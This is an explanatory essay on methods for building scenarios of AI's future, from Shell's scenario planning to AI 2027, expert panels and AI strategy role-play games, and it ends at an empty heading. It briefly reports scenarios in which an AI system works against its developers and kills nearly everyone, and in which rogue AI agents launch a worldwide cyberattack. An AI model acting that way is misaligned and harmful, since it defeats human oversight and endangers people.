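# Methods for producing diverse scenarios of AI's future beyond expert extrapolation

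## What a scenario is and how a set of scenarios is built

Scenarios of AI's future describe how artificial intelligence could develop and how it could affect the societies that adopt it. Governments, companies, research institutes and campaigners write them to test plans, to warn, or to start a debate. Most of these writers work in building, studying, funding or governing AI, and they tend to extend present trends into the future (trend extrapolation). Several methods exist for producing a wider range of futures, including asking members of the public, working with communities that technology planners usually ignore, and searching large numbers of combinations by computer. All of these methods borrow or depart from a conventional way of building scenarios that came out of nuclear strategy and the oil business, decades before today's AI industry.

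### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario is a causal account of one way the future could unfold, without a claim that it will. A forecast states what will happen or how likely something is to happen. "Half of all secondary pupils will use an AI tutor every week by 2030" is a forecast, and in 2030 anyone can check it. A scenario might describe how a marking scandal turns parents against AI tutors, the education ministry withdraws them, and richer families keep paying for them at home. It is not wrong if these events never happen, as long as they could have happened and the scenario explained why.

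Researchers who study the future have complained for decades that nobody agrees on what "scenario" means. Spaniol and Rowland (2019) tested this claim in *Defining scenario* by searching the literature for phrases such as "a scenario is" and counting the words in the 77 passages that really defined the term. The definitions overlapped a good deal. They described a scenario as a plausible, internally consistent story about the future that deals with outside forces its users cannot control and belongs to a set whose members differ in some way that matters. Agreement across the whole field may be weaker, because Spaniol and Rowland drew mainly on one workshop tradition, intuitive logics. Of the 378 relevant words they counted, 100 concerned time and only 23 concerned the difference between one scenario and another.

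A scenario is plausible when a group judges that it could happen, which is a weaker claim than saying it is likely. Wright and Goodwin point out in *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability* that any detailed scenario has a tiny chance of coming true because it combines so many separate outcomes. For instance, ten independent steps with a probability of 0.8 each have a probability of only about 0.11 of all occurring. But people who imagine a sequence of causes and effects tend to rate it as more likely than the probabilities of its parts allow, a bias that the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman attributed to what they called the simulation heuristic. Wright and Goodwin see using several scenarios with different chains of causes as one way to keep people from focusing on a single story. This is a good reason to work with a scenario set, meaning the group of scenarios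 that one exercise produces, and to read the scenarios together.

Not everyone keeps forecasts and scenarios apart. Börjeson and colleagues (2006), in *Scenario types and techniques*, count forecasts as scenarios because many people in the field use the word that way, and they concede that the early scenario writers would have objected. They sort scenarios by the question a user wants answered:

- Predictive scenarios answer "what will happen?" An AI example is a projection of how many pupils will use AI tutors in 2030 if sales keep growing at the present rate, perhaps with another for the case in which parliament bans them from primary schools.
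- Explorative scenarios answer "what can happen?" Here the example might be an account of what state schools could turn into if three firms came to own every usable tutor.
- Normative scenarios answer "how can we reach a given target?" A country wants every child to have a private tutor by 2040, human or machine, with no company holding the child's records, and the scenario writer works out what would have to happen for it to get there.

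FoAM's *scenario methods* further divides each type in two. Predictive scenarios are forecasts or what-if cases, explorative ones are external or strategic, and normative ones are preserving or transforming. A normative exercise can also start from a future that people want to avoid. *Choosing a perspective on the future*, from the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, even defended starting from unlikely goals such as world government, since the aim is to focus attention.

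### From RAND to Shell

Herman Kahn started the practice at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US military. According to Art Kleiner's *The man who saw the future*, in strategy+business, Kahn began in the late 1940s to tell short stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons, and the writer Leo Rosten suggested calling them scenarios. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (Millett, 2009) describes how Kahn laid out alternative paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union and so convinced the US Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to different outcomes, some much more desirable than others. Kahn insisted that the stories were hypothetical and attached no probabilities to them. He later founded the Hudson Institute, whose *The use of scenarios* warns against considering only the most plausible or conventional cases, since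 history keeps producing sequences of events that most observers would have found implausible.

In the 1960s Pierre Wack and Ted Newland, two planners from the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, sought out Kahn. Shell then planned with forecasts that looked six years ahead. Wack (1985) writes in *Scenarios* that managers had unconsciously designed this system for a world of "more of the same". His own early attempt at scenarios, for Shell's French subsidiary, combined two uncertainties about whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce and whether France would keep or loosen the rules that favoured its national oil companies. Wack thought the four resulting scenarios were of little use because they led only to obvious strategies that contradicted one another.

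Wack's team found it helpful to ask why each party would act as it did. They went through the oil-producing countries one by one and found none with both ample reserves and enough use for the revenue from pumping them. In most of the cases they examined, Saudi Arabia would earn more than its government could sensibly spend. A shortage by political choice therefore looked close to inevitable. In September 1972 the team showed Shell's top managers one family of scenarios in which the oil supply broke down around 1975 and another in which there was always enough oil. One scenario in the second family required what the team called three miracles at once, including producers willing to deplete their resources to suit their customers. The team included the second family to show managers how much they had to believe to go on as before. The disruption came in the autumn of 1973, earlier than the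 team had expected.

Wack wanted scenarios to change a manager's "microcosm", his term for the mental model of the world that the manager uses to make decisions. The 1972 presentations were well received, but no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on them. He concluded that a well-documented picture of the future achieves nothing unless it changes the manager's mental model. Wack was describing events he took part in. Kleiner, who admired him, adds that Shell often seemed to ignore the warnings in its own scenarios, to its detriment.

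In *The current state of scenario development*, Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007) regret that the two-by-two grid became the default for nearly everyone, when it is one of more than two dozen techniques. They credit Wack with creating it, but in his own article Wack treats a grid of obvious uncertainties as a beginner's exercise that planners need to get past. Kleiner reports a related complaint from Napier Collyns, a Shell veteran, that the original insights took years of research and the method had since shrunk to a workshop of three or four days.

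### The eight stages of intuitive logics

Intuitive logics is the workshop method that grew out of this practice. A group lists the forces that could shape an issue, picks out two large uncertainties and usually writes four stories from them. Wright, Bradfield and Cairns set out eight stages in *Evaluation of some of the recent enhancements of the “Intuitive Logics” method*. An invented case illustrates each one. The education ministry of a mid-sized country holds a workshop for twenty people to explore how AI could affect its state schools.

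In stage 1 the team sets the agenda: the issue, the working process and the time horizon. The ministry settles on "How will AI tutoring and AI marking change our schools by 2036?" Whoever writes the question decides much of what the scenarios will cover. Officials who buy software wrote this one, so it is about tools arriving in schools. Teachers might have asked who will still want to teach, and sixteen-year-olds might have asked what a school certificate will be worth. *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems* (Wright, Cairns and colleagues, 2019) discusses problems of this sort, where an analyst's choice of explanation depends on their view of the world. It argues that the inquiry has to take account of people who are remote from the decision and often excluded from it, including future generations.

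In Stage 2, participants work alone to write down driving forces, the social, technical, economic, environmental or political factors that shape how events unfold, and then pool their notes. A good note names a factor without saying which way it will go, like "level of provision of free Internet access in community buildings", a sample from Wright, Bradfield and Cairns. Their samples are numbered as high as 124, which suggests that a group can produce more than a hundred notes.

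At this point, the scenarios depend heavily on who takes part. If no participant teaches children whose home language the AI tutors handle badly, that difficulty will probably be missing from all four stories. Wright and Goodwin cite their colleague O'Brien's observation that participants regularly emphasise economic factors, such as exchange rates and interest rates, and then make them prominent in the scenarios.

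Some forces are almost entirely predictable. Wack called them predetermined elements and compared them to heavy rain on the upper Ganges, whose water is bound to reach the cities downstream within days. The number of eleven-year-olds in the ministry's country in 2036 is nearly as certain, because those children are already alive.

In stage 3 the group links forces that affect one another, gathers the linked ones into clusters and names each cluster. In stage 4 it gives every cluster two outcomes for the horizon year, extreme but still plausible. The ministry's team ends up with this:

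| Cluster | Driving forces in it | One extreme in 2036 | The other extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the software | Number of firms able to supply tutors; ministry's ability to build its own; law on pupils' data | Two foreign firms run it on their terms | A public body owns and runs it |
| Trust in machine judgement | Parents' attitudes; court rulings on exam appeals; position of teachers' unions | AI marks count in national exams | The law reserves every mark to a teacher |
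| Quality of the tutors | Error rate in school subjects; running cost per pupil | Good and cheap in every subject | Useful only for drill |
| Supply of teachers | Retirements; pay compared with other graduate jobs | Every post has a teacher | One post in five is empty |

In stage 5, the group places the clusters on a chart of impact against predictability to find its critical uncertainties, the forces with large effects and outcomes that are hard to foresee. The ministry's people agree that the quality of the tutors matters enormously, but they think they can predict that the tutors will keep improving. They can also estimate from the staff register roughly how many teachers will retire. So they pick control and trust as their critical uncertainties.

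Another group could easily have ranked the uncertainties differently. Head teachers in remote districts, who have lived with empty posts for years, might rank the supply of teachers first. Engineers who know how tutoring software fails might consider its quality very uncertain. Wright and Goodwin note that the uncertainties a group leaves out of its top two could have led to quite different scenarios, which is one way the grid narrows the range.

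Stages 6 and 7 are fairly mechanical by comparison. The team crosses the two outcomes of control with the two outcomes of trust and sketches the broad features of each combination:

- Subscription schools (private control, machine marks accepted). Two firms mark the national exams. In 2033 they double their prices, and by then no school has the staff to do without them.
- Tutors at home (private control, machine marks rejected). The law keeps AI out of assessment and most schools drop it altogether. Families who can pay go on subscribing, and the gap in results between rich and poor pupils widens.
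- One national tutor (public control, machine marks accepted). A public body runs a single system for every child. Small rural schools gain most from it, and every new government feels the temptation to edit the history lessons.
- The reading room (public control, machine marks rejected). Pupils use the public tutor as they would use a library, while teachers decide all marks and their workload barely falls.

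In stage 8, sub-groups write the storylines, giving the key events, their order and the cause of each. For Tutors at home, the story might open in 2029, when a marking system fails several thousand pupils who write in a regional dialect. Parents sue, the firm cannot explain the marks in court, and the unions, which had put up with the software, turn against it. Parliament then allows only teachers to mark pupils' work, and the firms, having lost the schools as customers, start advertising to parents.

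Scenario writers' own position affects which causes seem natural to them. Officials might well blame the whole affair on a faulty supplier, while parents of the pupils who failed might begin two years earlier, with a ministry that did not answer their letters. Wright, Bradfield and Cairns see a further weakness in reasoning forwards from present causes. It is easy to do, but it tends to produce plausible scenarios that are not very surprising, because people fall back on causal models they already know from the past and from current news. Some teams also ask how each interested party would react as the story unfolds, but Wright and Goodwin describe this stakeholder analysis as an optional step after the group has fixed its four scenarios.

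### The diversity of a set

The diversity of a set is how much its scenarios differ in their causes and outcomes. Differences in speed or tone alone add very little, so a cheerful and a gloomy account of the same chain of events are the same scenario.

Suppose the ministry had instead drawn up four scenarios that differ only in the year AI tutors reach every state school: 2028, 2030, 2033 or 2036. In each, the tutors get better and cheaper, schools buy them, and teachers move from explaining to supervising. One plan would serve for all four, with the budget moved to a different year. The scenarios from the grid differ in why things happen, so the same plan fares differently in each. A ten-year fixed-price contract with a private supplier protects the schools in "Subscription schools", wastes money in "Tutors at home", and gets in the way in "One national tutor".

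A rough way to compare the two sets is to average the number of causes in which each pair of scenarios differs. Four scenarios form six pairs. In the set that varies only the date, no pair differs in who controls the software or in whether people trust its marks, so the average is zero. In the grid, four pairs differ in one of these causes and the two diagonal pairs differ in both, so the average is 8/6, or about 1.3 out of a possible 2. This measure weighs every difference equally and covers only the causes that somebody thought to list.

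Wack made a similar complaint about scenarios that put the price of oil at $20 or $40 a barrel, because they only attach numbers to an uncertainty everybody already knows about. He did find a use for variants in timing. In 1973 his team wrote two "phantom" scenarios that delayed the oil disruption by 5 and 15 years, and used them to estimate how much Shell would regret preparing for a disruption that came late. Such variants help in deciding when to spend money, but they do not widen the range of what might happen. The grid does widen that range, but within limits. All four school scenarios assume that the tutors keep improving, because the ministry's team classed that cluster as predictable in stage 5.

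## How AI scenarios are built from practitioners' views

Teams that write about AI's future as a whole mostly turn to practitioners, whereas the ministry in the school example gathered its own officials. These teams use practitioners' views in three ways. Some write their own projection and ask colleagues to criticize it. Some interview experts or convene a panel. Others have people play presidents and chief executives and watch what they do.

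### Author-led projection

AI 2027 is the best-known projection written by the forecasters themselves. The AI Futures Project, a small research group in Berkeley, California, published it in April 2025. Its authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and the forecaster Eli Lifland. Kokotajlo's earlier projection, "What 2026 looks like" (2021), was a single timeline that followed computing power, better algorithms and companies' incentives.

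The inputs were mostly trends. Alongside the story, the team published separate forecasts of computing power, of when AI would program as well as the best human engineers, and of how quickly AI research would speed up after that. According to the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, the team based its computing forecast on chip production, hardware efficiency and supply chain limits, and worked out the largest training run that the best-supplied American company could carry out. It estimated that the leading company's computing power would grow about 3.4-fold a year, or nearly fortyfold in three years. The programming forecast relied partly on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, showing that the length of the tasks AI could complete kept doubling.

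The authors then wrote the story one period at a time, asking after each what would follow from it, until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and began again. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play companies and governments and act out how events might unfold, and collected comments from more than a hundred people, many of them specialists in AI governance or technical AI work.

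AI 2027 is one detailed timeline that splits in late 2027, when researchers at the leading company find signs that their best AI system is working against them. In one ending the company carries on, and by 2030 AI has killed nearly everyone. In the other it slows down, brings in outside researchers and builds systems that people can check more easily, and a small committee ends up with enormous power. According to AI 2027, the first ending was written without a particular outcome in mind, and the slowdown was added to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

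The two endings share almost all their causes. Expert feedback probably could not have done much to change this, because the reviewers were commenting on a story whose shape was already set. A reviewer can say that a date is too early or that a president would react differently, and the writers can fix it. It is much harder to say that the story should have been about something else, and a reviewer who thinks so may not comment.

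AI 2040: Plan A, which the same team published in July 2026, is a normative scenario, meaning that it recommends a course of action. AI 2027, by contrast, is a forecast told as a story, and it warns readers not to take either ending as a recommendation. Readers of Plan A have to ask whether its steps would work and whether anyone would take them.

### Interviews and panels

The Centre for Future Generations started from a list of factors. Its five scenarios of 2025, published as *The future of AI*, are meant for policymakers, European ones especially, who want to test their plans against more than one future. The team worked in roughly this order:

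1. It read existing scenarios, including Shell's and Kokotajlo's, along with data on AI trends, and drew up 25 factors that could change a major policy or investment decision. The published list has 22.
2. It gave each factor a definition with a yes-or-no answer. "Automated AI R&D", for instance, means that AI agents can speed up the whole process of AI research and development at least threefold.
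3. It kept nine factors that seemed as independent of one another as possible.
4. It considered every combination of the nine answers, a technique called morphological analysis, and threw out those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. Nine yes-or-no factors give 512 combinations.
5. It grouped the remaining combinations into about ten storylines, drafted them year by year and sent the drafts to outside experts.

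In step 3, the team dropped public backlash, which it defined as more than 70% of American, European and Chinese citizens wanting to shut down AI progress, because it saw backlash as an earlier cause that makes a treaty or a halt more likely. It dropped job loss because it saw it as a result of how autonomous AI becomes. Both judgements are reasonable if the question is how AI will develop, but they meant the team could write about backlash or job loss only as part of a storyline produced by other factors. The nine remaining factors concern what AI can do, whether it is safe, who leads, and how the United States and China behave.

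The team acknowledges that the filtering in step 4 was partly subjective. It excluded worlds where powerful open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) exist without large-scale misuse. It did this to keep the set small and because it considered misuse more relevant to policy, though it did not think such worlds unlikely. This exclusion is odd for a set meant to show a range of futures, because it removes one of the more optimistic possibilities for reasons unrelated to whether it could happen.

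Another filter seems to have removed more scenarios than the team intended. One factor is a "clear front-runner", a developer at least a year ahead of its competitors. Another is a narrow American lead, where the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. The team ruled out scenarios that combine the two without an international agreement. That makes sense if the front-runner is American, but the second definition, taken literally, also covers a world in which a Chinese developer leads everyone by a year, so the filter removes that too.

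The expert group had 20 members from academia, civil society and government. The Centre left out people with direct ties to industry to stay independent of commercial interests. The experts it consulted included Anson Ho of Epoch AI, which studies AI trends, Jeff Alstott of RAND, Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, and Kokotajlo and Lifland from the AI 2027 team. They commented on drafts from September 2024 and joined structured sessions that November. The Centre asked them whether the scenarios were plausible, what was missing and whether the main actors behaved believably. It also asked biosecurity specialists and experts on China about their own fields.

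The team had assumed that an AI arms race between states would lead to acute conflict, but some experts expected a long standoff, with countries taking measured steps and avoiding a direct clash. In response to this feedback, the team gave the Arms Race scenario an ending for each view. I think this is the best use of a panel among these exercises, because the team kept the disagreement instead of averaging it away.

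The finished set has five scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off), each with two endings. The team considered assigning likelihoods to them but decided against it. It introduces the set to readers with just two variables, whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor or several control advanced AI. This is nearly the two-by-two grid, although the team had chosen its method to get beyond two axes.

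The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes long-term technologies, began its AI Pathways project by choosing which futures to develop. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote two scenarios about directions they thought were often mentioned but rarely worked out in detail. In the Tool AI pathway, societies get much of what they hope for from advanced AI by building powerful systems that assist people rather than act on their own. In the d/acc pathway (for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration), many groups develop technology from the bottom up, with an emphasis on defence. Petrini and Erkers were responding to a debate they felt had narrowed to a few stories about human-level AI, short timelines and centralised control.

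The institute interviewed experts and took several rounds of written feedback. Each of the two scenarios lists 13 contributors, and no one appears on both lists. The d/acc contributors include Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and the economist Glen Weyl. The Tool AI contributors include the economist Anton Korinek, Saffron Huang of Anthropic and Joel Leibo of DeepMind. The institute also posted forecasting questions about milestones in each future on Metaculus, a prediction website, with a $5,000 prize for the best comments.

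Many contributors to the d/acc pathway work on the kind of technology it describes, so they can add detail about what is hard. Hearing why the pathway would fail requires asking people outside that group. A reader of the project's announcement on an online forum raised one such doubt about Tool AI, noting that only one of 39 forum users in his own survey had voted to ban AI agents. The project team replied that its interviewees had mostly liked Tool AI as an interim stage, and might have reacted very differently if it had been described as permanent. The wording of a question can apparently decide whether even specialists support a future.

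### The case for role-play

In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Shahar Avin (2024), a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, surveys the tools available for exploring AI's future, from novels to data trends. He thinks books by single experts contain good arguments but predict poorly because of bias, partial perspectives and hidden feedback between causes. Surveys of experts record what people believe but not why. Studies by mixed groups do better, though they tend to avoid the areas of greatest disagreement, which may need the most attention. Avin found hardly any realistic role-play about AI and, given the weaknesses of the other tools, thought there should be some.

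According to Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2019), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, role play suits problems where the outcome depends on several parties whose decisions affect one another, nobody has a good list of the options, and large organisations may have to work together. They add that people should expect big changes, because small ones can be extrapolated from the past, and that the parties should be in conflict, because opposition forces them to come up with ideas. AI meets all of these conditions fairly easily.

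In the early games, players chose a role, such as a health minister or the head of a robotics firm, and could attempt whatever they could think of, while a facilitator decided what happened. A game ran for four to eight turns, each representing one or two years. In each turn, players negotiated, took private and public actions, and then heard from the facilitator how the world had changed. In one game, three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the EU. It ended in 2035 with 17.1% unemployment, a mostly contented population living on a universal basic income, press reports of human-level AI that might or might not be safe, and China preparing to build a small city on Mars.

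Avin and colleagues also gave players a rule that about one action in ten should be something the player considers only 10% likely. If each of twenty decisions has a 10% chance of going an unexpected way, the chance that none of them does is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%. A game in which everyone always makes the most likely choice is therefore unlikely. A writer working alone can easily produce such a scenario, since writers usually choose the most natural next step.

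### Intelligence Rising

The loose game grew into Intelligence Rising, which has fixed rules. Four teams represent the governments of the United States and China and one technology company from each country. Each turn, every team chooses two policy actions of any kind and divides its research capacity between projects. Teams commit to their moves without knowing what the others have chosen, and they can keep some of their own moves secret. The facilitator then decides the outcomes of all the moves at once, often by rolling dice. Research advances through levels up to "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. A team that reaches that level may need a good dice roll for its system to be safe.

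Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, reviewed 43 games that three of them had facilitated between September 2020 and July 2024. Think tanks, university courses, training programmes, AI companies and insurers arranged most of the games. Five took place at effective altruism conferences, where many people already worry about AI. In at least 10 games, most players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, most were training to do so. At most four games had no expert in the room. Twenty-one games took place in Britain and seven in the United States. Players tended to be young, well educated and affluent.

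Some of what happened was fairly predictable. Governments spied on companies, companies poached researchers, and elections distracted the US team. Teams often formed national blocs without being told to, and players for the Chinese government and the Chinese company spent most of their turns at the same table. In the few games where the teams agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI together, at least one team usually cheated. In quite a few games, the trailing side attacked the leader shortly before the end.

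When a team was about to release radically transformative AI, the facilitator almost always asked whether it wanted to wait because of safety concerns. No team ever did, even though many of the players came from backgrounds where people talk about AI safety constantly and had often argued for it in their roles in earlier turns.

If an interviewer had asked the same people whether a company should release a system it had not shown to be safe, most would probably have said no, though this is a guess because nobody ran that interview. Interviews mostly collect opinions, while role-play can show how people act when a rival is one turn behind them, the agreement they signed may be worthless and somebody is waiting for an answer. The players' choices also depended on one another, and an interviewee can't provide the response of an opponent who has just stolen their research.

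The games are poor evidence of what governments and companies will do. The facilitators designed the game, ran it and wrote the study, and they wrote it mostly from memory because they had completed a written record for only 17 of the 43 games. They also judged the outcomes of the freely chosen actions, which made up most of the decisions. Players portrayed the Chinese government as more careful about safety than the companies, and at least as careful as the American government. But the players were mainly European and American, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues found them less comfortable in Chinese roles.

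The rules also produced some of the findings. The designers made companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early, so it's not very surprising that governments were usually late. They also set the pace of technology faster than they expected it to be, partly to shake players' assumptions and partly to keep the political world recognisable. To their dismay, they later found that this pace had been closer to reality than their own estimates. Some players resisted the idea that a single company could grow rich enough to dominate the future. The facilitators thought this might be a failure of imagination, given the precedent of the East India Company.

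### RAND's games

RAND runs games on a platform called Infinite Potential in which players respond to a crisis. In the American versions, they act as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on national security. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers four runs of the Robot Insurgency scenario, in which the committee faced a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. According to the report, someone playing the National Security Advisor leads the discussion, and players work out what the crisis means. RAND has run hundreds of such simulations for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games* page.

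A RAND report draws on 17 games held in Europe, or with European scenarios, between October 2025 and February 2026. Each game started from a plausible future in which progress towards artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human-level ability across most intellectual work) had moved faster than the governments trying to manage it. Players worked out an immediate response and a longer-term one. The report lists the issues they raised, and the capabilities and ready-made plans they thought Europe would need.

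Intelligence Rising and the RAND games are both role-plays, but a session of Intelligence Rising produces a scenario that no one knows beforehand, while the RAND games start with a scenario and produce a list of preparations. The RAND games can therefore reveal a range of responses to a future, but the range of futures depends on whoever wrote the crises.

### Does role-play beat expert judgement?

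In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), Kesten Green tested whether acting out a conflict helps people predict how it ends. He used six real disputes with known outcomes that participants were unlikely to recognise, including artists protesting to a government over financial support, football players demanding a share of revenue from team owners, and a nurses' strike over pay. Some participants read a description and predicted the decision using unaided judgement. Others took the roles of the parties and negotiated, and Green counted the decision they reached as the forecast. He also asked experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, to predict the decisions.

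Green (2004), in *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*, added three conflicts of types that game theorists preferred, in case the first selection had put them at a disadvantage. It had not. This is the share of forecasts that matched the real decision:

| Forecasters | Six conflicts (2002) | Eight conflicts (2004) |
|---|---|---|
| Students playing the roles | 64% | 62% |
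| Game theorists | 37% | 31% |
| Students using unaided judgement | 28% | 32% |

The people using unaided judgement in the table were students, so it does not compare role-play with experts. Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, does. Experts who used no formal method were right about a third of the time, no better than chance, while student role-players were again right 62% of the time. Experts who worked systematically from similar past conflicts reached 45%. Expertise made no apparent difference to accuracy, although experts had expected it to, whatever the method.

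J. Scott Armstrong, who has collaborated with Green, writes in *Assessing Game Theory* (2012) that role-play had half the error rate of unaided judgement in the first study and improved accuracy in five of the six conflicts. He thinks such large gains are rare in forecasting research. Merely asking people to imagine themselves in the other party's place does not seem to help. Avin and colleagues cite a study in which both experts and novices did very badly at this, presumably because one person cannot think through several rounds of move and reply.

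These results are impressive, but each dispute had only a few parties and one decision to predict. A game about AI's next decade has dozens of decisions that build on one another, so its ending is as unlikely to come true in full as any other detailed scenario and is not a reliable forecast.

Role-plays that don't match the real decision are also useful for producing scenarios. More than a third of Green's role-plays ended in a different decision from the real one, even though the players had the same briefing. Running one game many times with different groups would show several ways a situation could go, each reached by people responding to one another. Intelligence Rising's 43 games are something like this, although the mix of players and the facilitators' judgement also varied from game to game, as the outcomes did.

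Getting people to take the results seriously is a separate problem, as it was at Shell. Before New Zealand's electricity market changed in 1999, executives at Contact Energy role-played the managers of the new competing companies. The executives ignored the result because the players behaved so differently from how they believed sensible competitors would. A manager at the company later told Green that the exercise had "already foretold the future".

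### How far practitioners differ among themselves

A panel can make practitioners appear to share one picture of the future because its procedure merges their separate pictures. Hautala and Heino (2023) studied technology practitioners individually in *Spectrum of AI futures imaginaries by AI practitioners in Finland and Singapore* and, as the title indicates, found a range of images. The subtitle, "the unimagined speed of AI progress", suggests that practitioners can disagree about where AI is heading and still overlook the same thing, the speed of its progress.

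In the games, too, players with technical backgrounds concentrated on capabilities and breakthroughs, while those from policy or business paid more attention to regulation and markets. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also found that participants arrived confident in different beliefs about how AI would progress. Even the three facilitators, who describe themselves as similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, differ in how pessimistic they have become.

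Some of this variation may come from people's jobs more than from their personalities. Avin and colleagues cite a 1961 experiment in which people made different forecasts from the same numbers depending on whether the experimenters had called them cost analysts or sales analysts. If a temporary label can do this, a career at an AI company or a regulator probably has a larger effect. Recruiting from several professions should widen a set of scenarios somewhat, as long as the writers keep the differences instead of merging the interviews into one agreed storyline.

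### What varies and what stays fixed

The exercises look more alike once their differences are set beside the things they hold constant.

| Exercise | What varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | Whether the leading company slows down after a warning | Very fast progress, with an American company in front |
| The Centre's five scenarios | Speed of progress, number of leading developers, safety, rivalry, treaties | Nine chosen factors, with the United States and China as the main rivals |
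| AI Pathways | Which kind of AI people choose to build and who controls it | The assumption that people can steer AI deliberately |
| Intelligence Rising | Alliances, theft, treaties, attacks, who gets there first | Fast progress, a set path of technology, four powerful teams |
| RAND's European games | The players' responses | The opening crisis |

The Centre's set varies far more causes than the others. It is the only one here that includes a real slowdown in progress, in the Plateau scenario, where AI runs out of good training data and money. Even in Plateau, the team estimates that the computing power of the largest training runs at first grows 2.5 times a year, against 3.5 times in Take-off, before its growth slows. AI Pathways varies what sort of AI people want, which the other sets mostly do not.

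In nearly all of these scenarios, AI developers and the governments of large countries drive events. Gruetzemacher and colleagues defend this focus by reporting that when they added other teams to their early games, those without the capacity to build or regulate advanced AI had few moves and rarely affected the outcome. They think a larger game with more actors would be worth running, but that the added actors might make only a marginal difference.

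I find this only half convincing. If the question is who reaches the most advanced AI first, a teachers' union is probably marginal. But the game ends when someone gets there, so a player whose influence works through schools, courts or elections over twenty years has no time to use it. Avin and colleagues themselves acknowledged in 2019 that they had focused on powerful actors at the expense of people with marginalised standpoints, and suggested adapting the game for them.

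Some people also worked on more than one of these exercises. Kokotajlo and Lifland helped to write AI 2027 and advised the Centre for Future Generations, whose team also drew on Kokotajlo's 2021 timeline. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who contributed to the Tool AI pathway, had worked with Avin on the first version of the role-play in 2017. This overlap is natural in a small field and probably improves the detail. But when two of these exercises reach the same conclusion, for example that the course of the next decade depends mainly on automated AI research, both may reflect one group's view.

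## Why expert panels extend current trends, and when they are right to

Many people who write AI scenarios know one another, but a panel of strangers from the same field would probably extend current trends too. They would do so partly because of how specialists think and partly because of what their employers and clients want. Extending a trend is often sensible, though, and AI forecasters have quite often done worse than a simple trend line would have.

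### Why panels lean on the present

Specialists tend to view a question in terms of the part they work on. Wright and Goodwin call this a frame and give the example of Scottish textile producers who regarded other Scottish firms as their main competitors, although foreign companies were the more serious threat. Even accurate forecasts of what other Scottish mills would do would not have helped them. Engineers who train AI models have data on computing power and test scores, so they are likely to base their forecasts on those and to think late, if at all, about whether hospitals or courts will accept the results. Nationality can also narrow a frame. In the National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), an American committee warned that forecasters who rely mainly on Western experts and data risk blind spots, partly through "cultural mirroring", roughly the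 assumption that people elsewhere reason as one's own society does.

Experts also keep using outdated assumptions. The political scientist William Ascher called this habit assumption drag in *Forecasting* (1978), which examined fifty years of expert forecasts of population, the economy, energy, transport and technology. *Social Security and the Politics of Assumptions* (Light, 1985) lists it as one of four reasons why forecasts for the American pension system had gone wrong, along with the social and economic environment, technique and politics. A careful pension forecaster might update wages every year but keep a birth rate that somebody chose long ago, because it came with the model and nobody thinks to check it.

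Anchoring particularly affects numerical estimates. People start from whatever figure is in front of them and adjust it too little, and panels regularly supply such figures. In a Delphi, a repeated anonymous survey of experts, the organisers report the group's first answers before asking again, so that participants can reconsider. Some participants will move towards the group's figure because they have learned something and others simply because they have seen it, and the organisers can't tell which from the second-round numbers.

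People also overestimate how many others share their opinion, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. When everyone on a panel comes from one profession, nobody argues for an assumption they all seem to hold. At the ministry's workshop, the whole team took it for granted that AI tutors would keep improving. Even real agreement is weak evidence. Ascher (2005), in *Forecasting for Environmental Decision Making*, notes that environmental forecasters commonly share outlooks, methods and data, so similar results do not make their forecasts more reliable.

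Experts usually have a professional stake in what they forecast. Someone who has spent fifteen years on a technology probably expects it to work, and may lose funding by forecasting that it won't. A stake can also lead people to overlook dangers. Wright and Goodwin note that nobody gets credit for preventing a disaster, while the cost of prevention is immediate. They ask whether airlines would have paid for armoured cockpit doors before the attacks of September 2001.

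Clients often want a single answer. Ascher describes an old "compulsion" among forecasters to project only the most likely trend, and thinks they have made remarkable progress in giving it up. But forecasters are still tempted to understate their uncertainty for fear of losing credibility, and policymakers tend to find a forecast more useful when it matches what they already believed.

The usual way to combine a panel's estimates is to take the median, the middle estimate. Suppose the ministry asks five people what share of pupils will use an AI tutor every week in 2036, and they answer 5%, 55%, 60%, 65% and 70%. The median is 60%. The person who said 5% expects a court to hold the ministry liable for the tutors' mistakes, but a report that gives only the median omits both that estimate and the reason for it.

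Real panels contain plenty of disagreement that a median can hide. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports repeated surveys of AI experts about the technology's future. About half of the variation in their forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

*Expert biases in technology foresight* (Bonaccorsi, Apreda and Fantoni, 2020) reviews research on many of these biases and on ways to reduce them. Besides anchoring, false consensus and overconfidence, it covers desirability bias, which leads people to judge what they hope for as more likely, and the planning fallacy, which leads them to underestimate how long a task will take. These two would make a panel expect change too soon, while anchoring and assumption drag would mostly make it expect too little change. A panel can therefore err in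 either direction, depending on which biases are stronger.

### Checks on past panels

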